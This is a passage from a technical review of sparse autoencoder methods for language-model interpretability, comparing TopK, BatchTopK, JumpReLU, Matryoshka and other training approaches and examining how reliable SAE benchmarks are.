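In GPT-2 Small, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than L1 autoencoders with the same L0, and the gap widened as the dictionaries grew. Their reconstruction error was similar to that of gated autoencoders, but they preserved the language model's predictions better. The refinement test described earlier showed no sign of shrinkage in TopK autoencoders.

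TopK may also make latents easier to describe by removing weak activations. Gao and colleagues used a program to find short token patterns that summarized the text activating each latent. The share of activations these patterns captured was over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly more false alarms.

Dead latents are a serious problem, because a latent that is never among the k largest receives no training signal from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized each encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder column and added the auxiliary loss described earlier. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

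Another drawback is that the fixed budget gives every token the same number of latents, whether it has one clear feature or fifty. Some inputs therefore lose real features, while on others the spare latents pick up interference. Gao and colleagues considered this a limitation and suggested constraining only the average number of active latents.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this by sharing the budget across a batch. For a batch of n inputs, the encoder keeps the n × k largest readings, whichever inputs they come from. Suppose k is 2 and the input in the table shares a batch with another whose readings are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. TopK would keep 2 and 1 from the first input, and 1.5 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall (2, 1.5, 1 and 0.6), so the first input has three active latents and the second has one.

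This makes an input's activations depend on the other inputs in its batch, which would be awkward when studying a single sentence. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over several batches. The result is a JumpReLU autoencoder in which every latent has the same threshold.

A shared threshold is not necessarily a disadvantage. By the calculation above, JumpReLU would also give every latent a threshold of √λ if the columns were perpendicular and all readings were accurate. Separate thresholds should help when some latents are less reliable than others.

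Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens. With an average of 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and better preserved the model's predictions on both models. One BatchTopK autoencoder used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few latents were the start-of-text token, which carries little information.

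The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. BatchTopK did better on both measures in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma 2 2B, it had a lower reconstruction error at every sparsity level, but it preserved the model's predictions better only in the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents. The short training may have put JumpReLU at a disadvantage. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 LessWrong post, reports that the original JumpReLU training method needs around 2 billion tokens and often appears broken for the first billion, because L0 hardly responds to the penalty.

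### How many true features L1 and TopK recover

Bal's toy experiment, described earlier, compared L1 and TopK autoencoders with about four active latents per input. Bal also trained both types with more active latents and counted how many of the 22 well-represented features each dictionary recovered. A decoder column pointing in the opposite direction to a feature also counted as a match. The results are averages over three training runs:

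| Method | Active latents per input | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Some of the recovery gap between L1 and TopK at about four active latents probably arises because the L1 autoencoder had 0.4 more active latents. Between four and six active latents, TopK's recovery fell by about 23 percentage points for each additional latent. At that rate, the difference in L0 would account for roughly 10 of the 23 points between the methods.

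With nine or more active latents, both L1 and TopK failed to recover the features, and TopK had no clear advantage even though its reconstruction error was much lower. Each of the 22 features was present in 5% of inputs, so an average input contained only about one. An autoencoder that can combine nine or more columns in an eight-dimensional space can reproduce such an input in many ways, so minimizing reconstruction error does little to favor the true directions. Removing shrinkage doesn't help with this, and a poor choice of L0 hurt recovery more here than the choice between L1 and TopK.

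The 100% figure also overstates how well the TopK autoencoder detects features. Bal presented each of the 22 features on its own to a TopK autoencoder with four active latents. For two of them, the matching latent never activated, although the cosine similarities were above 0.999.

Both cases involved pairs of features that the toy model stored in opposite directions. One decoder column counted as a match for both features in a pair because the score ignored its sign. But the latent activated only for the feature it pointed toward, since its reading for the other was negative. Bal did not run this check on the L1 autoencoders in the table, so their 77% may be too high for the same reason.

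### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent collections of autoencoders for large open models use JumpReLU or TopK. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They penalized the squared difference between L0 (the number of active latents) and a chosen target, rather than L0 itself. Researchers can therefore specify L0 in advance, much as they can with TopK.

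McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that activate too often, which were the main weakness of the original JumpReLU autoencoders. An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty is simple to add to JumpReLU because a latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0, so the approximate gradient used for the L0 penalty also works for this one. The team now says it is less excited about basic research into new architectures than about using autoencoders to study circuits and investigate strange model behavior.

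*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a similar collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen trained TopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents each and k = 100 on all 48 layers.

Anthropic's 2025 recipe, described in the previous section, separates a feature's presence from its strength less strictly than the original JumpReLU method does, because its tanh penalty trains all the autoencoder's parameters, not just the thresholds.

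This recipe appears to be easier to train. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, L0 responds promptly to the penalty, and the method works in toy models where the original JumpReLU had failed. One possible reason is its wider window for estimating gradients, though other parts of the recipe could also be responsible. Anthropic uses a width of 2 with activations scaled to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is about 40 times as wide as the original window after adjusting for scale, so many more inputs would help train each threshold.

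Researchers who trained their own autoencoders usually chose BatchTopK in 2025, according to the same post. The author attributes this to its ease of training, but expects JumpReLU to do better where latents need different thresholds. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's version of JumpReLU outperformed BatchTopK when many latents were active. The test measured how well classifiers trained on the activations of just 16 latents could identify known properties of the text.

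The L1 penalty now appears mainly in older dictionaries, toy experiments and comparisons, and as one component of newer losses, such as those of gated autoencoders and the adaptive elastic net. Bal's 2026 study audited a widely used early-2024 L1 autoencoder for GPT-2 Small.

L1 also has one advantage in toy data. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* finds that L1 autoencoders settle at the correct number of active latents over a wide range of penalty coefficients. The example at the start of this section suggests why. Any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.6 keeps the three real features and excludes the interference, so changing the coefficient within that range changes the shrinkage but not L0. TopK finds the same three latents only if the researcher already knows to set k to 3. The Anthropic version of JumpReLU also tends to settle at the correct number, though less consistently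 than L1.

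## Training methods aimed at surplus features

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders enforce sparsity without shrinking the activations of active latents, but they still favor using few latents on each input. That preference alone encourages latents that represent combinations of features, and specific latents that take over a general latent's role. Researchers who want to prevent surplus features have therefore changed other parts of the training.

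### How far the incentive reaches

As mentioned earlier, a lemma in *C²R* states that L1 and TopK both favor splitting and absorption when the reconstruction is equally good. The proof considers a general feature and a specific one with perpendicular directions. Some inputs contain only the general feature, at strength z₁. The rest contain both, at strengths z₁ and z₂. The specific latent takes over a share α of the general feature, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On inputs with both features, the activations are then

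general latent: (1 − α)z₁

specific latent: √(α²z₁² + z₂²)

As in the earlier calculation with strengths of 1, the sum falls as α rises, so L1 favors complete absorption. For TopK, the proof compares only α = 0, where two latents are active, and α = 1, where one is.

The lemma covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. Its proof applies only when no input contains the specific feature alone. This includes hierarchies such as "starts with S" and "short", but not features such as "red" and "triangle" that also occur separately. The number of latents stays at two, so the lemma doesn't explain why a dictionary would need more. It also doesn't explain why a dictionary would learn exact duplicates, because the L1 penalties are equal when z₂ is zero.

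The proof also holds only if the two strengths keep the same ratio on every input, an unstated condition. When the ratio varies, absorption may be only partial, as described earlier. Suppose "short" always has strength 1, while the general feature varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. L1 still favors absorbing 0.5 of the general feature, but both latents then stay active on almost every input, so the count of active latents barely changes.

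In practice, however, TopK fixes the number of active latents and minimizes the error. If only one latent is available for these inputs, the average squared error is 0.79 with separate columns for the two features and 0.04 with a column halfway between them. A low limit on active latents therefore favors absorption even when strengths vary. If both latents can be active, absorption helps only by freeing a place for some other feature. This fits the earlier finding that absorption is more common in autoencoders with fewer active latents.

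### Consistency across a batch

*C²R* attributes splitting and absorption to losses that score each input separately. Two copies of a latent can divide the occurrences of a feature between them, and the loss on any single input is the same as with one latent. The proposed remedy measures each latent's activations across a whole batch:

n = √(f(1)² + f(2)² + f(3)² + …)

Here f(i) is the latent's activation on the i-th input. If a feature has strength 1 on 100 inputs in the batch and one latent covers them all, n is 10. If two copies cover 50 inputs each, n is 7.07 for each copy, or 14.14 in total. Bach and colleagues' second penalty, described earlier, favors reusing latents for the same reason.

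Penalizing every pair of latents in this way would also merge unrelated features. *C²R* therefore pairs each latent with the one whose decoder column is most similar, and weights the pair by their squared cosine similarity, or by zero if the cosine is negative:

consistency loss = average over latents of cos² × (n + n of the most similar latent)

In hierarchies, the cosine discourages absorption more than the batch norms do. Suppose a general feature occurs in 100 inputs and a specific one in ten of these, all at strength 1. The two norms add up to 13.2 without absorption and 14.0 with complete absorption. Their sum is lowest, at 13.0, when the specific latent has absorbed a quarter of the general feature, so minimizing the norms alone would lead to slight absorption. But as absorption increases, the squared cosine rises from 0 to 0.5, and its product with the sum of the norms rises steadily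 from 0 to 7.0. The loss therefore acts mainly as a penalty on similar columns, which an earlier method, OrtSAE, applies directly.

The table shows results averaged over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active per token. Output fidelity is 1 if the language model's predictions do not change and 0 if they worsen as much as they would from zeroing the layer. Column similarity is the average cosine between each decoder column and its nearest neighbor.

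| Method | Output fidelity | Column similarity | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.10 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.036 | 1.07 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 1.04 |

C²R cut absorption by about two-thirds without lowering fidelity, though its advantage over OrtSAE is within the margin of error. The evidence that it reduces splitting is much weaker. Average splitting amounts to one extra latent across 26 letters for C²R, compared with 2.5 for BatchTopK. On Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK, OrtSAE, Matryoshka and C²R all had the same amount of splitting.

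C²R should suit duplicates better than other surplus features, but these measurements do not count duplicates. Column similarity is a poor substitute because the loss lowers it directly, and the loss could also push apart two real features with similar directions. The batch norm also cannot detect copies of a very rare feature, because if the feature occurs only once in a batch of 2,048 tokens, n has the same total whichever copy is active.

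### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, protect general latents by making them work alone. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several reconstructions at once:

loss = ‖x − y₁‖² + ‖x − y₂‖² + … + auxiliary loss for dead latents

The first reconstruction, y₁, uses only the first latents in the order. Each later reconstruction uses a larger dictionary that includes all the earlier latents. In the main experiment, the five dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK determined which latents were active.

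In an example with two dictionaries, the smaller has a latent for "starts with S", and only the larger also has a latent for "short". Both features have strength 1 on the token "short". If each latent represents its own feature, the smaller dictionary misses only the "short" part, for an error of 1, and the larger one reconstructs the token perfectly. If the "short" latent has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, the "starts with S" latent is off, and the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore doubles the total loss from 1 to 2.

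This protection works only if the general latent first appears in a smaller dictionary than the specific latent does. If both first appear in the same dictionary, every term of the loss includes both or neither, so the incentive for absorption is unchanged.

Nesting can also discourage latents that represent combinations. In the earlier example with 100 words and ten topics, a dictionary of 110 latents can represent every word and topic separately, but only about a ninth of their 1,000 combinations. A later latent for a combination would reduce the number of active latents only if the separate word and topic latents turned off, and that would raise the smaller dictionary's error.

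Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and no longer activated the one for female words. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female names had no such gaps.

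On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka autoencoders had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. They explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. With more active latents, they preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK did.

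Small dictionaries can distort general latents in another way. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that an autoencoder with too few latents blends correlated features, because reproducing two features imperfectly can leave less error than reproducing one perfectly. Suppose that one latent must represent both a general feature, present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs and only alongside the general one. The best column then points about 13 degrees away from the general feature, toward the specific one. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka autoencoder are deliberately small, so their latents may include parts of more specific features, although the loss terms for the larger dictionaries work against this.

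### Fixed parents and a reusable core

Unlike a Matryoshka autoencoder, *Tree SAE* explicitly assigns most latents a more general parent latent. A child can activate only when its parent is active, which prevents complete absorption. If the "starts with S" latent turned off on "short", its child for "short" would turn off too. Partial absorption is still possible because any positive activation of the parent allows the child to activate. A nested loss like the one above discourages partial absorption.

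In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAE had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders but reconstructed activations better than they did. Its main weakness is the number of dead latents, because a child cannot learn while its parent is inactive. Training periodically moves dead children to parents with more reconstruction error, but this does not fully solve the problem.

The tree experiments also show that joint activation is weak evidence of a hierarchy. One latent responded mainly to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A latent for these political words therefore passed the usual joint activation test for being its child. *Tree SAE* adds a second test, which requires the decoder columns of both latents to point toward the specific concept.

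Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address a different kind of surplus: latents that appear in one training run but not in the next. After training a Matryoshka autoencoder, they score each latent in its smallest dictionary by how strongly its contribution affects the language model's next-token loss. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, fix the directions of their encoder rows, reset everything else and train again.

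After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. New autoencoders continued to use these latents but almost entirely stopped using 197 random directions. Absorption was lower than with ordinary Matryoshka training, but the latents became much harder to describe when very few were active. The method leaves the rest of the 65,000-latent dictionary in place, so it identifies a reusable core without removing the surplus.

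### Groups for features with several dimensions

Some features need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, for example, the months of the year form a ring. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that such features must split when too few latents can be active. Suppose that a feature fills part of a q-dimensional space at length t, and that at most k latents can be active for it. If k is less than q, reconstructing every point to within an error of ε takes at least

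C · (t/ε)^((q − k)/k)

columns, where C does not depend on ε. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the allowed error multiplies this minimum by 32 if one latent can be active, by 4 if two can and by 2 if three can. If six can be active, a fixed set of columns is enough for perfect reconstruction. That set has six columns if activations can be negative and twelve if, as usual, they cannot.

Their synthetic experiment with TopK fits this. With 64 active latents, about 32 columns, or two per dimension, supplied 90% of the reconstruction of a 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active latents, the number rose to 647 and the reconstruction was worse. Four-dimensional features needed about eight columns in both cases. A ring has only two dimensions, so this theorem does not force it to split unless the budget leaves just one latent for it.

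L1 adds an incentive to split even when the budget is large enough. Suppose that a dictionary has one perpendicular column for each of the feature's dimensions. Shrinkage leaves an error of the same size, λ, along every column in use. An extra column of length 1 with coordinates c₁, c₂ and so on can have a dot product with this error of

λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

Unless the new column repeats an existing one or its opposite, this is greater than λ, so activating the column reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This inequality extends the earlier condition u + v > 1 to any number of dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such column lowers the average loss if the penalty is not too strong and the activations are the best possible for each input. The theorem does not cover TopK.

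The subspace-aware autoencoder applies sparsity to groups of columns. Each group has a vector of activations, which can be negative. The encoder keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms and passes their values through unchanged. As shown earlier, extra columns always lower the L1 penalty on a circle. But a group with two columns counts as one active group at every angle, so adding more columns doesn't lower the number of active groups.

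A second penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with one continuous feature, one active group and a weak enough second penalty, the best solution represents the whole feature with a single group. They do not extend this proof to inputs with several features.

Groups create another incentive to combine features, because a group with six columns can represent six unrelated features and still count only once when several are present. In synthetic data, groups matched to one-dimensional features used about 7.1 dimensions without the second penalty and 4.2 with it, so even the penalized groups used more dimensions than the feature required.

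On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 groups of six columns with ordinary autoencoders that had the same total number of columns. The rate of complete absorption of first letters was 8.7% with the groups and 21.4% with the best ordinary autoencoder. A classifier that used one group could tell which member of a family, such as which weekday, was in the text 86% of the time, compared with at most 69% using up to six ordinary latents. The groups preserved the language model's predictions slightly less well, scoring 98.7% compared with 99.7% for BatchTopK. They were also harder for language models to describe, as one would expect if some groups combine several features.

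### Training on the model's later behavior

The methods above still train latents to reconstruct activations, including parts that hardly affect the language model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a measure of the change in the output:

loss = KL(predictions with the reconstruction, original predictions) + c · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

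The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training keeps the language model frozen and changes only the autoencoder. A second version of the loss adds the squared error in the activations of later layers, to make the language model reach its predictions in a similar way.

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries of 46,080 latents on GPT-2 Small and compared three that did similar damage to its predictions:

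| Training target | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The reduction in live latents is less consistent when the autoencoders have similar numbers of active latents per token. In that comparison, training on the output alone left more live latents than ordinary training in two of the three layers tested. The second version left 3,000 to 6,000 fewer than ordinary training in each of the three. A higher learning rate also reduces the number of live latents with any of the three targets, so the number depends on more than the training target.

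End-to-end training is suited to preventing latents that describe variation the language model ignores, like the noise in the two-Gaussian example. It keeps the L1 penalty, so the autoencoder can still lower its loss by combining or absorbing features that affect the output.

Training on the output alone also leaves the dictionary poorly determined. Braun and colleagues found that two such runs learned quite different features, while the second version gave similar dictionaries each time. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary autoencoders.

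### Choosing the size by description length

Sharkey's 2024 agenda judged dictionaries by how briefly they describe a language model, but it lacked a formal definition. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, supplied one later that year. To transmit an input's activations, a sender has to identify each active latent and give its strength. With D latents and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

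L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

A GPT-2 Small autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 active per token and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The published figure is 13,993 bits, but the formula gives about 2,006. By either figure, this dictionary needs more bits than the autoencoder.

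In the formula, a larger dictionary increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. Doubling D adds one bit per active latent, so in the GPT-2 example it is worthwhile only if it lowers L0 by about three. The formula leaves out the bits needed to store the decoder columns because they become negligible as the amount of data grows. The earlier calculation with names and word order included them, so it penalized large dictionaries more.

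A more exact version uses how often each latent is active. Suppose that two features each occur in 10% of inputs, and ignore their strengths. The table gives the average number of bits needed to state which latents are active:

| Inputs with both features | Two latents | Three latents, one for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as often as chance predicts) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.859 |

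A count of active latents favors the third latent in both rows, but description length favors it only when the features occur together at least about 2.5 times as often as chance predicts. Unlike L1 and L0, description length also penalizes duplicate latents that split a feature's occurrences between them. For example, one latent active on 10% of inputs takes 0.469 bits, while two copies, each active on 5%, take 0.573 bits in total.

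For hierarchies, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending a specific latent's state only when its general latent is active. *Tree SAE* later used a similar rule, allowing a child latent to activate only with its parent. The resulting code is never longer than one with separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", but it saves very little when the features are rare. If animals occur in 10% of inputs and half of the animals are birds, it takes 0.569 bits instead of 0.573.

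Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among trained autoencoders, not as a training loss, so the method requires training many of them with different sizes and sparsity levels. They tested it on images of handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the largest dictionaries stored nearly whole digits and the smallest stored small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description length had latents for pen strokes that many digits share.

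## How corrections are tested

Most papers that propose a replacement for the L1 penalty support it with a graph of reconstruction error against L0. The researchers train several autoencoders with each method, at different levels of sparsity, and plot each one as a point. A method whose curve lies below another's reconstructs activations better with the same number of active latents.

### What the graph can show

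Shrinkage directly raises the error plotted in this graph. Suppose that two autoencoders have the same perpendicular decoder columns and activate the same latents, but one of them subtracts 0.512 from every activation. Each active latent then adds 0.262 to the squared error, so with 40 active latents the error is 10.5 higher. Removing the shrinkage lowers the error without changing the number of active latents, so the point moves straight down. Better decoder directions also reduce the error, so a lower curve doesn't prove that there is less shrinkage. That is why Gao and colleagues needed a separate refinement test.

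A graph of reconstruction error against L0 may not show surplus latents, or may make them look like an improvement. Composed latents and full absorption can lower L0 without raising the error, and duplicate latents that split a feature's occurrences change neither. Karvonen and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* that an unlimited dictionary with one active latent per input would look perfect on this graph.

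### Too few active latents

A dictionary with the wrong directions can also look better on the graph than the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using toy data with correlated features.

Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a small component of the first. When the researchers made the correlations negative, that component was negative too.

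A simplified case explains both results. Suppose feature B has strength 1 and occurs in 60% of the inputs that contain A and 30% of those that don't. Suppose also that only A's latent is allowed to activate. The decoder bias can supply 0.3 of B on every input. Adding another 0.3 of B to A's contribution raises the total to 0.6, the best guess for inputs that contain A. If B were less common with A than without it, the best correction would be negative.

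The larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and about 11 features present per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 50 latents:

| L0 allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features |
| 11 | Every feature learned correctly |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were correct |

With an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true features had an error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder would therefore look better on the usual graph of error against L0, even though the other one has the correct dictionary.

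Those two numbers somewhat exaggerate the benefit of mixing, because the autoencoder built from the true features had no decoder bias. A trained autoencoder can use its bias to add back the average of whatever it leaves out. If the feature strengths are close to 1, a rough calculation suggests that this difference could account for about a third of the gap. The five-feature experiment is cleaner evidence, because training moved away from directions that were already correct.

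This fault does not depend on L1. The main experiments used BatchTopK, and experiments with JumpReLU gave a similar pattern.

### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows how many features a language model has active on a typical token, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that they could measure without knowing the true features. They subtract the decoder bias from each input, then take the dot product of the result with every decoder column. For a batch of b inputs, they sort all the dot products from largest to smallest and record the one at position n × b.

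Suppose a batch has 100 inputs with 11 features present per input, and the dictionary has 50 latents, which gives 5,000 dot products. If the bias is zero and the columns are the true perpendicular features, about 1,100 of these products are positive and the rest are zero. With n = 18, the score is the 1,800th largest product, which is zero. If the columns are mixtures of features, many latents have positive dot products with inputs that do not contain their main feature, so the score rises.

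In the toy data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11, though it barely changed just above that. Starting with too high an L0 was easier to correct than starting too low. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared the score with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a known property from only a few latents. In layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers did best just before that rise. In layer 12 of Gemma, the best L0 was about 200 to 250.

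The score detects too few active latents more reliably than too many. In layer 5 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 above the one that gave the best classifiers. For JumpReLU autoencoders in layer 12, the score barely rose at high L0, and the classifiers stayed fairly accurate.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked a public collection of autoencoders and found that most had an L0 below 100. They conclude that most published autoencoders are too sparse. Their conclusion is plausible for Gemma 2 2B, but the collection covers many models and layers, and they estimated the right L0 for only three layers in two small models.

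### What a right L0 assumes

The toy data have a correct L0 because each feature is a single direction, is either present or absent, and has a latent available for it. A language model might meet none of these conditions. For example, a property that lies on a circle usually takes two active latents to represent exactly, although it is arguably one feature. A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features cannot have an active latent for every feature present.

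An average L0 that is right for the dictionary as a whole may be wrong for individual latents. In layer 12 of Gemma, raising L0 from 200 to 750 brought many of the dot products closer to zero but also produced a separate group of large ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU could correct this because it has a separate threshold for each latent, but BatchTopK cannot because it applies the same threshold to all of them.

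The best L0 also depends on the purpose. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a higher one improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, below the range that worked well for sparse probing in *Sparse but Wrong*.

### Eight tests instead of one

*SAEBench* was an attempt to replace the single graph with a range of tests. It includes the usual measure of damage to the language model's predictions and seven others, most of which measure whether latents correspond to separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with L0 between 20 and 1,000.

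The table compares L1, gated, TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. It covers six of the eight tests, mostly in the usual range of L0.

| Test | What it measures | Best of the four | Position of L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions | TopK | Last |
| Absorption | Whether other latents take over part of a first-letter latent's role | Matryoshka | Last |
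| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change a city's country without changing its language | Matryoshka | Last |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender | Matryoshka | Last |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact | Matryoshka | Last |
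| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a known property | Matryoshka | Highest score of all, but with L0 above 200 |

TopK and gated autoencoders did better than L1 autoencoders but worse than Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption, RAVEL and the two deletion tests. On loss recovered with fewer than 100 active latents, gated autoencoders ranked second and Matryoshka third. L1 autoencoders were not clearly worse than the others on the remaining two tests, which measure how easily a language model can describe the latents and whether editing them can suppress knowledge of dangerous biology.

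A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on other measures. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but they worsened absorption for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The Matryoshka advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker representation of the tested concepts.

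### Are the tests reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found serious problems with the two tests that delete latents. When the targeted perturbation test deleted 50 or more latents, scores fell during training, as if training made the autoencoders worse. On synthetic data with known features, the score from deleting ten latents was almost unrelated to how closely the dictionary matched those features (rank correlation −0.03).

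The spurious correlation test did better on the synthetic data with ten latents, where the correlation between its scores and dictionary quality was 0.65. With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with ten latents, an autoencoder built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

Without them, the case for Matryoshka on *SAEBench* depends on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit the absorption test. The overall RAVEL score hardly changed when Chanin repeated the test on the same autoencoder, but it can't be checked against known features because the test requires a real language model. In the original sparse probing test with one latent, the scores of two autoencoders must differ by at least 0.035 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. Karvonen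 and colleagues found that scores on this test fell in a narrow range, so the high score for L1 could be partly noise. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of five lowers the required difference to 0.004.

A reliable score could still be too easy to achieve. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, constrained parts of autoencoders to random values and trained the rest. In one version, each decoder column had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The constrained autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones:

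| Measure | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result is limited because a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. A column can satisfy the limit and still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas a random direction in Gemma 2 2B typically has a cosine of about 0.02. The constrained columns could therefore contain much of what the trained ones had learned. The experiment still shows that columns can score high on these tests while pointing far from any feature.

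### Synthetic data on a larger scale

Tests on synthetic data, where the features are known, avoid many of these problems if the data resemble a language model's activations closely enough. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes a dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies where a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. Some features are far more common than others, and an average input contains 34 features.

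The researchers trained 4,096-latent autoencoders with L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the L1 coefficient during training until L0 reached a chosen target.

Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true feature directions best and detected the features most accurately, despite poor reconstruction. Their best average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained with the correct labels. Matching pursuit reconstructed the inputs best but learned poor features. As the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, making the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved but its features matched the true ones less closely. The improvement came from accidental overlaps between features, and on the usual graph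 it would have looked like a better result.

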